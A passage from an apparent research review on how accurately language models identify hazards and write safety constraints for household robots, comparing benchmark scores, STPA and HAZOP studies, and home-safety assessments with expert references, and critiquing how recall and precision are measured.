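| Robot part | The arm, gripper or tool that the constraint applies to | Gripper with bowl |
| Scene entity | A person or object | Child |
| Relation | Distance, region, orientation or velocity | Distance |
| Mode | The kind of limit, such as a minimum or maximum | Keep at least |
| Threshold | The number that sets the limit | One metre |

In one of their own examples, a person watches television while the robot feeds them. The model writes one tuple that keeps the robot out of the region between the person and the screen, and another that limits its speed. This format can specify distance, speed and direction, unlike the one Brunke and colleagues used.

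Wu, Tong and colleagues tested the system in 130 simulated homes, 30 of which contained care equipment such as hospital beds and patient hoists. Three third-party annotators labelled the correct constraints for each scenario. To test how well the model wrote constraints, the researchers gave it a correct scene graph, a structured record of the people, objects and robot parts in the home and how they relate.

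| Task | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Feeding | 91.0% | 94.8% |
| Meal preparation | 88.2% | 92.1% |
| Grooming | 86.0% | 89.0% |
| Bathing | 90.3% | 90.0% |

These scores are high, but Wu, Tong and colleagues do not say whether the scores include E²-CARE's hard constraints, which the robot must never break, such as avoiding collisions and keeping a minimum distance from people. They say that they defined these constraints in advance and that the language model writes the soft ones, which the robot may relax when it cannot satisfy everything. Elsewhere in the same paper, though, they describe the model as deriving both kinds.

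If the scores include predefined constraints, which are always correct, they overstate the model's performance. For example, if half the constraints in the reference were predefined, an overall recall of 90 percent would mean that the model had found only 80 percent of the constraints it had to write itself.

If the scores cover only soft constraints, they measure the model's own work, but much of that work concerns comfort and preference, such as not blocking the television. Some of it concerns injury, as in Wu, Tong and colleagues' example of a robot that controls the direction of a knife blade when somebody is nearby. The designers would still set the distance between the robot and the person, which is probably the first thing an engineer would specify.

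Wu, Tong and colleagues also do not specify how closely the thresholds of two constraints must agree to count as a match. For example, a constraint that keeps a knife ten centimetres from a person has the same first four parts as one that keeps it a metre away, but it is unclear whether the two would match.

Wu, Tong and colleagues also ran a version of the method from Brunke and colleagues in the same homes. They measured how much of the time the robot satisfied all the constraints, not whether the model had written the right ones. Across eight care situations, the robot did so 66 to 96 percent of the time with E²-CARE and 43 to 72 percent with the older method. They report that the older method often produced spurious constraints between objects and did not account for people. In one case, it restricted how the robot held a knife but left the blade pointing at the person. The older method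 was designed for objects on a table, so a model that did well on a tabletop test could still miss hazards that depend on where a person is.

### Household risks that a model helped to list

In *IS-Bench*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead asked models to look at a household scene and describe in ordinary language what could go wrong, with no set of relations to choose from.

To start building the reference, Lu, Chen and colleagues showed GPT-4o scenes from Behavior-1K, a collection of simulated household activities, along with the objects present and the tasks a robot might do there. They asked for at least 15 safety tips per scene. Each tip had to be an action the robot could carry out, such as moving electrical appliances away from water before pouring it. They also told GPT-4o to focus on harm to people and ignore harm that affected only the robot.

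People then checked the results and removed risks that were extremely rare or hard to simulate. This left 30 safety principles in ten categories, including fire, electric shock, falling objects, chemicals and food contamination. GPT-4o identified the principles that the robot might break in each household task and turned them into goals that software could check. To cover principles that the original tasks did not test, the researchers added hazards, such as a bottle of oil on the stove. The benchmark has 161 scenarios and 388 risks.

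Most of IS-Bench measures what a robot does during a task, but one part comes closer to rule writing. Before planning, the model describes the safety issues it needs to consider, and GPT-4 judges whether the description covers each risk on the benchmark's list. The score is a form of recall. There is no matching measure of precision, so pointless warnings don't lower a model's score.

The 16 models covered between 25 and 66 percent of the listed risks. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, and GPT-4o came second with 53 percent, although it had helped to write the list. When GPT-4o built the scenarios, it could check each task against the principles it was given, but in the test it had to identify the risks on its own.

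GPT-4o seems to have had more trouble identifying risks than handling the ones it was given. With only a general reminder to be careful, it met 61.5 percent of the safety goals that came up as it worked. When Lu and colleagues gave it the exact goals, it met 91.2 percent. An incomplete list of rules could therefore cause serious harm, because a robot may follow the listed rules and still miss a hazard the list omits.

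In the procedure that Lu and colleagues describe, people made the reference list by filtering and verifying GPT-4o's suggestions, and did not write a separate list of their own. Any hazard that GPT-4o failed to suggest was probably left out of the reference, so missing it would not lower another model's score. Models trained on similar text may well miss similar hazards, which would make their recall look better than it is.

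Suppose a home has 40 hazards and a model-written reference includes 30 of them. A second model finds 20 of those 30, so its recall against the reference is 67 percent. If it finds only 2 of the other 10, its recall for the whole home is 55 percent. The benchmark cannot measure this lower figure because its reference omits those 10 hazards.

None of the 30 principles in the benchmark covers scalding a person, even though the prompt asked for harm to people. A model that warned that hot soup could scald a child would therefore get no credit for the warning. Three of the principles do mention hot liquid or heating liquids. They tell the robot to let a hot container cool before putting it on wood or plastic, to let hot liquid cool before refrigerating it, and not to overfill a container it is about to heat. The benchmark files these under fire, breakage and water damage.

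The filtering may have made this worse. The simulator reproduces only the changes that the robot causes, not what people in the home do, so risks such as a child wandering into the robot's path are hard to simulate.

### Why these scores run high

Two of these tests included GPT-4o. It found 99 percent of the reference constraints when Brunke and colleagues asked about each pair separately and 78 percent when they asked for everything at once. In IS-Bench, where it received pictures, a list of objects and an open question, it found 53 percent. The hazards and scoring also differed, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but this order is what one would expect if much of the score depends on how strongly the question hints at the answer.

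A small vocabulary prevents false mismatches caused by differences in wording, and it also hints at the kinds of answer expected. In *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety*, Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues (2026) tested a similar restriction with newer models. Their system describes a hazard as a pair of objects, a short description and one of five relations to avoid: above, below, inside, between or collision. They compared a plain prompt with one that required the model to choose from a set of predefined functions, such as "avoid above", and fill them in.

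| Model | Hazards missed, prompt | Hazards missed, functions | F1, prompt | F1, functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.0% | 7.5% | 82.8% | 86.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.9% | 60.3% | 23.2% | 38.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27.0% | 23.9% | 60.6% | 77.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 6.3% | 10.8% | 77.6% | 89.5% |
| GPT-6 | 2.5% | 3.8% | 93.4% | 96.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.7% | 23.6% | 99.3% | 86.6% |
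| Gemini ER 2 | 13.2% | 41.5% | 91.1% | 73.8% |

The functions raised F1 for five of the seven models, but four models missed more hazards with them. Claude Fable 5.1 had a higher F1 but also missed more hazards. If the share of missed hazards equals one minus recall, its precision must have risen from about 66 to 90 percent, so its F1 rose because it dropped extra hazards, not because it found more of the annotators' hazards. The two Gemini models had lower F1 and missed more hazards, perhaps because the function format hindered them.

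The experiment does not isolate the effect of vocabulary, since the plain prompt may have named some of the same relations. Sosa Guzmán and colleagues also describe just nine scenarios, of which only three contain a hazard that the robot can avoid by moving differently, and they do not say who decided on the correct answers. An F1 of 99.3 percent is weaker evidence on a test this small than it would be across a whole home.

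However, a fixed vocabulary does not guarantee a high score. In *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had people label which of 93 written safety rules applied to each of 150 combinations of task and scene. A small trained network that chose from the same rules had a recall of 37 percent and a precision of 40 percent, and it matched the human labels exactly in only 4 of the 150 cases. Choosing the rules whose text embeddings were most similar to the task and scene did worse, with a recall of 24 percent.

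The network was not a language model and did not write any rules. Wu, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned larger models that read both text and images, then gave them incomplete sets of rules. The models restored about 98 percent of the missing rules in 30 new scenes. The models' complete corrections, which also included a revised plan, were exactly right in only 35 to 67 percent of the faulty cases they caught. So a fixed set of rules seems to help most when the model choosing from it is already capable and has seen similar examples.

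The vocabulary can also limit the reference, because annotators who may label only distance, region, orientation and velocity cannot record any other kind of hazard. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that has to move a desk lamp whose cord has caught on the handle of a glass pitcher. The robot can obey every distance rule, keeping its arm well clear of the pitcher, and still drag the pitcher off the table. "Caught on" is not among the five relations that Sosa Guzmán and colleagues use or the four in E²-CARE, so a model that missed the cord could still have perfect recall on a reference limited to those relations.

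Correct scene descriptions also help the models. In E²-CARE, the scene graph already contains the person, the knife and their positions, which a robot in a real home has to work out from its cameras. When Wu, Tong and colleagues had the system perceive the scene itself, the share of time in which it satisfied all constraints fell by 4 to 10 percentage points, depending on the situation. They did not publish precision and recall for that condition, so it is unknown how much worse the written constraints became.

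Lu and colleagues saw a related effect in IS-Bench. Drawing boxes around the relevant objects in the pictures raised the share of risks that models named by an average of 13.5 percentage points. Describing the starting layout in words also made the robots' behaviour safer, but they suspect that the descriptions leaked some of the answers. For example, if a description mentions stains on a plate, the model doesn't have to notice them itself. Similarly, a prompt that mentions a child playing on the route gives the model the main hazard of the soup errand.

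Finally, the labels probably reflect what an attentive person would notice, which is a reasonable standard for keeping water away from a laptop. But an engineer who worked through the guide words for a robot holding a knife would also ask what happens if the gripper opens too early, and a therapist might ask whether the person in the chair can move out of the way. Neither concern is easy to express as a relation and a threshold. A reference written by these experts would probably contain more hazards that the systems cannot express, so recall against it would be lower.

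## Model hazard analyses compared with those of safety engineers

Safety engineers and other safety professionals have checked language models' hazard analyses of water heaters, fire extinguishers, car brakes and printing presses. None of these is a household robot, but the reviewers had professional safety training, which the annotators in the robot studies may have lacked.

How much a comparison with safety engineers can show depends on what the engineers did. If they rated the model's list, the result shows roughly how much of the list was sound, which resembles precision. Measuring recall requires a separate analysis that engineers completed without the model's help. If engineers corrected the model during the analysis, the final score measures the model and the engineers together.

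### Engineers rating a model's work

Simon Diemert and Jens Weber ran the water tank study mentioned earlier, *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, on the January 2023 version of ChatGPT, which used GPT-3. They described three versions of a water heater. The simplest had one heating element and one thermometer, and the more complex ones added valves and a second feedback loop. For each version, they combined the controller's actions with STPA's guide words to make yes-or-no questions. One question was whether switching the heater on too early could heat the outgoing water above 90 degrees Celsius. Diemert and Weber, both experienced STPA users, then coded every word of the answers as correct and useful, correct but not useful, or incorrect.

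| Version of the heater | Questions | Answers with something useful | Answers with something incorrect | Share of words that were incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest | 6 | 5 | 3 | 11% |
| Middle | 28 | 20 | 14 | 17% |
| Most complex | 44 | 25 | 29 | 36% |

Overall, 64 percent of the answers contained something correct and useful, and 59 percent contained something incorrect, so at least 18 of the 78 answers contained both. In one of them, ChatGPT correctly replied that opening the inflow valve too early would not overheat the water. It wrongly added that the valve has no effect on the temperature. The water flowing in cools the tank.

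The 64 percent figure is generous because an answer needed only one useful word to count, although every answer that counted had at least 23 useful words. Only about a third of all the words were correct and useful. Errors also rose from the simplest heater to the most complex, which is a bad sign for homes, since a kitchen with a child in it is harder to describe than any of these heaters.

Two of Diemert and Weber's choices make the study less informative about safety rules. First, they coded the safeguards that ChatGPT often suggested, such as monitoring the water temperature, as correct but not useful, because the question was only whether an event could happen. Those suggestions were the part of the output most like a safety rule. Second, Diemert and Weber told ChatGPT that there were no dangerous events beyond the ones they had named. In preliminary trials without that statement, ChatGPT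 described others, such as the water freezing in the tank.

Collier, Gruss and Abrahams, in *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?* (2025), used an open question and more familiar objects. They chose six product types from a US database of recalls: fire extinguishers, dehumidifiers, hammers, window blinds, dry erase boards and bath toys. In November 2023 they asked ChatGPT 3.5 how each could fail or injure someone. They then had it put the failures into a failure mode and effects analysis, a table that scores each failure for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. They also had it suggest remedies.

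Thirteen product safety professionals with at least two years' experience rated the results on a five-point scale from poor to excellent. They gave 24 assessments, none of which covered the bath toys.

| What the professionals rated | Good or better | Very good or excellent |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness of the failures listed | 79% | 54% |
| Accuracy of the failures listed | 71% | 50% |
| Completeness of the remedies | 71% | 46% |
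| Accuracy of the remedies | 71% | 46% |
| Severity scores | 46% | 25% |
| Difficulty-of-detection scores | 35% | 22% |
| Likelihood scores | 30% | 22% |

The 79 percent for completeness is less impressive than it sounds because "good" was the middle of the scale. It also doesn't measure recall, because the professionals read ChatGPT's list without first writing their own. Readers can easily think a list is complete when they haven't noticed what it leaves out, and Siddique (2026) argues in *The Competence Shadow* that reading a model's analysis first narrows what engineers then look for. One professional did notice that the fire extinguisher analysis left out the pressure vessel, which is so critical that it needs regular outside inspection.

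Several comments were about vague advice. One professional wrote that the advice about hammers would make as much sense for a steak, a car or an airplane. A robot rule such as "do not harm anyone" is similarly vague. Other advice was specific but impractical, such as building eye protection into a hammer or keeping a fire extinguisher wherever people use dry erase markers.

Collier and colleagues also gave the same prompts to ChatGPT 4, Microsoft Copilot and Perplexity. Each listed some useful failures that the others missed. Combining several models' lists would probably raise recall, but it would also combine their invalid suggestions, and the researchers found that merging the lists by hand took a lot of work.

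The professionals also objected that ChatGPT mixed up failures, causes and effects. For the window blinds, for example, it listed strangulation as a way the product fails rather than as the resulting injury. *Using ChatGPT for STPA* (2024), a set of slides about a satellite, applies a stricter test. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions, and the slides report that ChatGPT produced no hazard that fit this definition. When asked to try again, it suggested that the satellite's processing unit fails to execute commands correctly, which is a component failure and so a possible cause of a hazard.

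In the soup errand, "the gripper motor fails" would be a cause and "the robot holds hot soup above the child" a hazard. A scorer who accepted only entries worded as hazards could give a model zero for a list of real dangers. That seems too strict for household rules, since a rule about checking the gripper might still protect the child.

Some later studies of HAZOP also rely on expert ratings. In *AI-assisted HAZOP*, Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) combined prompting techniques, including worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, to analyse a deployable water production system. System experts reviewed the output for coverage, accuracy and usefulness. The study presents model-written HAZOPs as support for early hazard identification, with caution still needed in some parts of the assessment.

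Liang and Sin (2026) say in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation* that they chose expert assessment because few industrial HAZOPs are available as references. Their system writes about 200 worksheet rows in 20 minutes. An engineer who spent one minute on each row would need more than three hours to check them, and this check would not identify what the system had left out.

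### Model output beside a finished analysis

In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) compared ChatGPT's work with two STPA analyses that experts had already published. One covered automatic emergency braking in cars, and the other a system that adjusts customers' electricity use when supply is tight. The comparison focused on unsafe control actions, the part of STPA closest to safety rules. For the brake command, the experts had listed four: not braking, braking when no collision threatens, braking too late, and braking for too long or too short a time.

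Qi and colleagues tried three ways of working with the model:

- Single request: they named the system and the method, and ChatGPT did the whole analysis.
- Step by step: they requested each stage of STPA in turn but did not question the answers.
- Dialogue: experts analysed each answer and added their own knowledge before asking the next question.

With a single request, ChatGPT missed some of the unsafe control actions on the experts' lists and found some that the experts had not listed. When it worked step by step or in dialogue, it found every action on the experts' lists, so recall was 100 percent for both systems. It also found actions that the experts had not listed, and it added the most in dialogue.

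The step-by-step result is the most relevant to a model working alone. Dividing a large question into smaller ones seems to have helped, as in Brunke and colleagues' robot arm study. The dialogue result is harder to credit to the model, because experts supplied some of the knowledge.

There are other reasons for caution. Both expert analyses were already published, so ChatGPT's training data may have included them. Qi and colleagues also rate the step-by-step method as only partially identifying hazards and their causes, so its perfect score applies only to the unsafe control actions. They conclude that the model, with careful design, may outperform human experts, but a longer list supports that conclusion only if the additional items are correct and worth acting on.

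A second experiment shows that the wording of a prompt can raise precision while lowering recall. Qi and colleagues used three kinds of prompt for 38 control actions in the electricity system: a plain question, one that added a role and general instructions, and one that specified the elements STPA requires, such as the type of unsafe action, its context and its link to a hazard. The STPA prompt raised the share of correct answers by about 9 percentage points over the plain question, but it produced 1.5 fewer correct unsafe control actions per question than the general prompt. The STPA prompt would therefore look better in a household study that reported only precision, though the general prompt might look better if the study reported only recall.

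Qi and colleagues also varied the complexity of the system diagrams, and their result differs from Diemert and Weber's. The share of correct answers rose by about 3 percentage points from the simplest to the most complex diagrams, and the confidence interval excludes a fall of more than about 8 points. The two results are not directly comparable, because Diemert and Weber counted incorrect words and Qi and colleagues counted incorrect control actions. Experts took part in the dialogue, which may also explain the difference. A robot's owner who simply asked a model for rules would not have their help.

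### High similarity, few valid scenarios

In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) had four models write complete HAZOP worksheets without human help. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, a Llama model and a Gemini model each received the same prompt and the same piping and instrumentation diagram, which shows the pipes, valves and sensors of an industrial plant. The researchers compared the models' worksheets with one that an expert had prepared.

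All four models scored an F1 above 86 percent for similarity to the expert's worksheet, but only 19 to 37 percent of their scenarios were semantically valid. Siddique cites this range as evidence that models are inconsistent, but mistakenly credits it to "Qi et al." instead of Lee and colleagues.

The two results are compatible only if the F1 score measures something looser than matching hazards. An F1 above 86 percent requires a precision above 75 percent, even with perfect recall. If the score counted whole scenarios, more than three quarters of each model's scenarios would match one of the expert's, and most of them would presumably be valid. The score more likely reflects similar wording or similar entries in individual worksheet cells.

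HAZOP worksheets make this kind of false agreement easy because they use the same guide words and technical terms on every row. A model could write that the soup robot moves too fast because of a faulty sensor, and that the soup goes cold as a result. Each part would resemble an engineer's entry, but the row would not describe a danger to anyone.

Gemini wrote the most scenarios, an average of 34.3 per worksheet. If its share of valid scenarios was within the reported range, about 7 to 13 per worksheet were valid. An engineer using the worksheet would have to separate these from more than 20 invalid ones.

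In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) also had ChatGPT and Gemini work alone. The models carried out an STPA and an analysis using the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, which examines how ordinary variations in a system's functions can combine. Both models' analyses had weaknesses, but those from ChatGPT were generally more comprehensive and followed the prompt more closely.

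*Exploring the Role of Large Language Models* (Seldon, 2025) compares hazard analyses, safety goals and functional safety requirements written by models with the work of experienced engineers. The models worked from descriptions of real systems, and the comparison covered relevance, completeness and compliance with safety principles. A household study would need a similar design, because safety goals and requirements specify what a system must do, much as robot rules do. Seldon concludes that models can help engineers with documentation, traceability and passing on knowledge, but should not replace them.

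### Experts correcting the model

Iyenghar (2025), in *Clever Hans in the Loop?*, reports complete agreement between ChatGPT and an expert reference on four machines: a motorised gate, an autonomous transport vehicle, a weaving machine and a printing press. The study used GPT-4-Turbo and followed the machinery standard ISO 12100.

ChatGPT identified hazards, estimated their risks and proposed a required performance level for each. These levels run from a to e, with e the most demanding, and specify how reliable a safety function has to be. ChatGPT's answers were compared mainly with the levels in a published report on machine safety, and safety experts reviewed them. In a second prompt, ChatGPT was asked to reassess the risks with certain protective measures in place. The table shows one safety function or hazard for each machine.

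| Machine and hazard | Reference | First answer | Answer to second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate crushes a person | c | d | c |
| Vehicle hits a worker | d | d | c |
| Weaving machine crushes fingers | d | d | d |
| Press moves too fast with its guard open | d | d | c |

The second prompt corrected one wrong answer but made two right ones wrong, which the experts then had to correct. Iyenghar reports that average accuracy rose from an initial 85 percent to 100 percent after expert feedback. But the procedure required refining the prompts until the answers matched the reference, so it could end only in complete agreement. The final score shows that experts could steer the model to a known answer, but not that the model and the experts would have agreed independently.

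The initial 85 percent is closer to a measure of independent agreement, but it is probably too high for hazard identification, because the prompts contained much of the answer. The prompt for the gate was to list all potential hazards, with a focus on crushing and shearing, the two hazards in the reference. The prompt for the printing press suggested all three safety functions in the reference.

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from its questioners. Iyenghar uses the name to warn about models that produce correct-looking answers without solving the problem, and the warning fits these prompts well.

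ChatGPT suggested some hazards that the prompts had not mentioned, including flying debris and chemical exposure at the printing press. Iyenghar counts these as improvements to the analysis, and the experts who reviewed the results considered them thorough. At least some of those experts came from innotec, a company Iyenghar is affiliated with, so an independent panel would be a better test.

Siddique describes a 2024 study by Charalampidou and colleagues in which experts had to change about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 wrote for an STPA.

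*From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to Reliable Hazard Identification*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, describes AS-PHALT, a three-phase tool with correction built into the procedure. First, an engineer briefly describes the system, and the tool turns the description into requirements that the engineer checks and edits. The tool then proposes hazards in a fixed format, guided by categories from safety standards, so that the engineer can remove duplicates and irrelevant items. Finally, it estimates severity, exposure, probability and how easily people could avoid the harm.

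The early check is useful because an error in the description can affect every later step. If the description of the soup errand left out the child, an engineer could add the child before the model proposed any hazards. An engineer who saw only the final list would have to notice that hazards involving the child were missing.

The institute's researchers tried this approach on a small collaborative manufacturing case and also let the model search safety documents for relevant passages. According to the abstract of *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification*, the structured procedure produced a better hazard list than an ordinary model and took less of the experts' time than a traditional workshop. However, the list was less complete than the one experts produced alone. The abstract gives no figures for this difference, so the gap could be one minor hazard or several serious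 ones.

This comparison is unusually useful because it includes a model alone, a model with expert checks, and experts without a model. Iyenghar's study has no equivalent of experts without a model, apart from the published reference that its experts were working towards. A household version could use the same three conditions, with engineers listing the hazards of the soup errand before seeing the model's rules.

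### Results from newer models

Most of these error rates are now out of date. GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are several generations old, and even the study by Lee and colleagues, published in February 2026, tested an older model, GPT-4o. Newer models would probably make fewer of the simple mistakes about valves and temperatures that Diemert and Weber recorded.

Rating risk may be a more persistent weakness. The professionals in Collier and colleagues' study were least satisfied with ChatGPT's numerical scores, and the much newer models that Wu and colleagues tested in SAFARI also rated risk poorly. The tasks differ, so comparing the results doesn't directly measure progress.

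Tetteh and colleagues offer some evidence that newer models find more. Their tool prevents one kind of omission by creating an empty entry for every combination of controller, action and type of unsafe control action. The model must fill each entry or explain why it does not apply. They used the tool to analyse its own design and checked the results against 29 safety principles for tools of this kind. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together recovered 26 of the principles, and a weaker pair of models recovered 15.

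The procedure was the same for both pairs, so the difference probably comes from the models. But the researchers drew the list of principles from their own STPA of such tools and used a keyword search to check whether each principle was present. The list therefore can't replace one that engineers wrote independently.

An entry for every combination also guarantees only that the model's analysis covers each control action on the list. In the soup errand, the analysis would have to cover the robot moving too early, too late or for too long. The model could fill in every entry without mentioning the child, because the child is part of the action's context, which the list doesn't include.

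### What carries over to homes

The methods of questioning should carry over best to household robots. A model can go through the guide words for moving, gripping, lifting and letting go as easily as for a brake or a heater. Some of the physical hazards are similar too. An autonomous vehicle that hits a factory worker and a robot that hits a child are both moving machines that fail to stop in time. Obi and colleagues adapted hazard categories from machinery and robot standards to household commands.

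*ARGOS* (2026) objects that these methods assume a fixed list of functions. An engineer analysing a heater knows every command its controller can give, but nobody can list in advance every order a household robot might receive, such as carrying soup or hanging a picture. *ARGOS* proposes a different method for deriving safety requirements from open-ended instructions, so it may overstate how serious the problem is.

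The robot's basic movements form a short list even though its orders do not, so the objection is only partly right. "Let go too early" is worth considering whether the robot is holding soup or a picture. But the consequences depend on the object, the room and the people nearby, so an analysis of the movements alone would miss much of the danger. A household study would need to test the same model on many combinations of task and home, because good results on one errand would not show how it handles others.

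Severity ratings carry over poorly from one setting to another. Siddique gives the example of a humanoid robot whose arm moves unexpectedly. The severity is low in a supervised factory cell, high in a rehabilitation clinic, where patients have limited mobility, and critical in the home of an older person with dementia, who may not recognise a warning. A model that agreed closely with engineers about factory robots could therefore still underestimate the severity of the same movement in that home.

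Workplace studies also assume that people can be trained, wear protective equipment and stay out of marked areas. Collier and colleagues found the same assumption in ChatGPT's advice about consumer products. One professional complained that ChatGPT treated the product as if it were in a workplace and went straight to enforcing protective equipment. Such advice would be useless for the soup errand, because nobody can train a toddler to keep clear of a robot.

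Lee and colleagues criticise the models' HAZOP worksheets for relying heavily on procedural safeguards, where an engineer would also use physical protection. By contrast, Collier and colleagues found that of ChatGPT's 114 remedies for consumer products, 63 removed the hazard through design, 17 added a guard or protective equipment, and 34 relied on warnings or training. The balance between types of safeguard evidently depends on the system and the prompt.

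Robot safety rules are procedures, so a model's bias toward procedures would not lower its score in a study limited to rules. The model could score well with "carry the soup slowly" and "stay away from the child", even though an engineer might first have put a lid on the soup.

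## Home safety assessments by models and by occupational therapists

A few research groups have had models assess homes for dangers to residents, as occupational therapists do. None of these studies involves a robot, so a model could find every hazard in a bathroom without writing a rule about what a robot may do there.

The results are still relevant to household rules, because a robot can make many of the hazards a therapist lists worse. It can leave a box at the foot of the stairs, switch off the hall light or put the telephone back out of reach. In the soup errand, its wheels could bunch up the mat that the grandmother crosses to reach the table. A model that doesn't identify the mat as a danger to her is unlikely to write a rule about it.

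### A direct comparison, still unpublished

Peking University Third Hospital has registered the study that comes closest to comparing a model with a therapist (NCT06962696). Clinical Trials Finder's *Assessing the Performance of GPT-4o in Evaluating the Safety of Home Environment* describes a plan to enrol 20 people in Beijing aged 65 or over and photograph seven areas of their homes: the entrance and the paths to it, hallways, stairs, living room, kitchen, bathroom and bedroom. GPT-4o and an occupational therapist each assess the photographs using the Home Environment Assessment scale and suggest changes to the home. A second therapist then compares their results and suggestions.

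Because GPT-4o and the therapist answer the same items, the researchers can report kappa for the assessments. The suggested changes are open-ended, so the second therapist has to decide what counts as a match.

However, the first therapist also works from the photographs. The study can therefore show whether GPT-4o interprets pictures as a therapist does, but not whether it finds the hazards a therapist would find on a home visit. Because only one therapist assesses the photographs, it will also be hard to distinguish GPT-4o's errors from that therapist's biases.

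The plan is to look for significant differences between the two assessments, which is a weak test with 20 homes. If the hospital compares only total scores, it could also miss disagreements about particular hazards. For example, GPT-4o might mark the lighting and the bath in a home where the therapist marked the mat and the stairs, and each total would be two.

The hospital does not appear to have published any results as of December 2026. Syfrah (2025), a website that republishes trial records, gives October 2025 as the completion date, but the record was last updated in June 2025 and still lists the study as recruiting.

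### Advice that raters judged safe

Do, Suresh and colleagues (2026) published ratings of a model's advice in *Leveraging Multimodal Large Language Models for Fall Risk Reduction in Older Adults*, but did not compare the advice with a therapist's. They gave a Gemini model 27 photographs of lived-in rooms and had it recommend ways to prevent falls. One version of the system used a plain prompt, while the other used structured instructions and based its advice on patient leaflets from STEADI, a fall prevention programme run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Both versions also edited each photograph to show the room after the recommended changes.

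The raters did not know which version had produced which output. Each version received 54 ratings, or two per photograph.

| Rating | Plain prompt | Grounded prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred overall (4 ties) | 10 of 54 | 40 of 54 |
| Unsafe or inappropriate recommendation | 1 of 54 | 0 of 54 |
| Edited picture showed the changes faithfully | 46 of 54 | 43 of 54 |
| Edited picture was implausible or added a hazard | 6 of 54 | 6 of 54 |
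| How actionable the output was, out of 5 (median) | 3 | 5 |

The raters clearly found the grounded advice more useful. The study can't show that it was safer, because the safety results for the two versions differ by a single rating. The upper confidence limits for the true rate of unsafe advice are 9.8 percent for the plain prompt and 6.6 percent for the grounded one.

More importantly for a comparison with expert lists, the published results do not include a count of missed hazards. If a room had a loose mat, a trailing cable and poor lighting, advice that recommended only a brighter lamp could still be rated safe and actionable. Do and colleagues call for tests against the current standard for in-home assessments, to find out whether the system's advice is comparable to a professional's. They designed the system to supplement occupational therapy, not replace it.

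Some of the changes in the edited pictures made no sense, including where the model put the soap and how it moved furniture and a door. A resident can ignore these mistakes, but a robot told to make the room look like the picture might copy them.

### Therapy programmes are not hazard lists

Occupational therapists have compared ChatGPT's work more directly with their colleagues' in treatment planning, another part of their job. Inoue, Sawamura and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT and Occupational Therapy*, took five published reports on stroke patients who also had depression or low motivation. They gave GPT-4 each patient's background and initial assessment, without personal details, and asked for a therapy programme. Five therapists, each with more than ten years' experience, then scored how well GPT-4's programme agreed with the published one, from 0 (complete disagreement) to 4 (complete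 agreement).

None of the 25 scores was above 2 (partial agreement), and the average was about 1.3. The therapists said that ChatGPT's programmes were general and took little account of the individual patient. One woman's programme included adjusting her surroundings "as needed" to ensure safety and reduce stress, which is too vague for a robot to act on.

The low scores are weak evidence of whether ChatGPT can find hazards such as a loose mat, because a therapy programme sets out exercises and activities. The reference was also narrow. One published programme relied on an arm support called MOMO, and several therapists marked ChatGPT down for leaving it out. Another therapist might well have left it out too, but no other therapist wrote a programme from the same notes for the study.

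*Artificial intelligence in occupational therapy* (Değerli, Özata Değerli and Kars, 2026) used a broader reference, the answers of 111 therapists. ChatGPT and the therapists answered nine questions about three cases, covering the choice of theoretical model, assessment and intervention. On each topic, ChatGPT's decisions were similar to the therapists' in one case and significantly different in the other two. These were also clinical decisions, so they are only indirect evidence about home hazards.

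### Photographs scored against a reference

Researchers have tested models on many pictures of homes, but usually without reference answers from therapists. In *TSHA*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models on indoor photographs, generated videos and panoramas. GPT-4o drafted the reference answers, and people audited a sample of them. GPT-4o also scored the open-ended answers in the main results, which could favour models that describe hazards the way GPT-4o does.

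The results depended heavily on the form of the question. When asked whether a scene contained any hazard, the models were right between 27 and 91 percent of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the correct description from four options 91 percent of the time, but its accuracy was only 71 percent on open questions, where it had to find the hazards itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 55 percent with the four options and 76 percent on the open questions. The open questions used different material and a different scoring method, so the two sets of scores are only roughly comparable, but a high score on multiple-choice questions does not guarantee that a model will find hazards unprompted.

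The closest completed comparison between a model's assessments of photographs and those of professionals comes from building sites. In *Exploring a Multimodal Conversational Agent for Construction Site Safety*, de Marco, Niederwieser and Siegele (2025) had GPT-4o assess 100 construction photographs. Three certified Italian safety managers, each with at least five years' experience on site, agreed on a reference list of hazards for each photograph. GPT-4o's precision averaged 0.56 and its recall 0.72. In a typical run it found about 110 hazards, missed about 43 and raised about 85 false alarms.

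de Marco and colleagues write at one point that GPT-4o found fewer than half of the hazards, but their own counts show that it found almost three quarters. The lower figure seems to come from their main score, 46.6 percent, which divides correct detections by the total of correct detections, misses and false alarms. They also ran the test five times with nearly identical results. That shows the output was stable at the settings they used, which minimised random variation, but not that it was right.

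A second study suggests how much the prompt matters. Chaudhary, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt to Protection*, tested five models with three prompts on 16 construction photographs in which a panel of 17 professionals had identified 120 hazards. The first prompt asked for all potential hazards. The second added a list of ten sources of energy that can injure people, such as gravity, motion and electricity, with examples of each. The third also included three photographs with the hazards labelled. The table shows the results for GPT-4o, the model used in both studies.

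| Study and prompt | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Chaudhary and colleagues, plain request | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Chaudhary and colleagues, list of energy sources | 0.33 | 0.68 |
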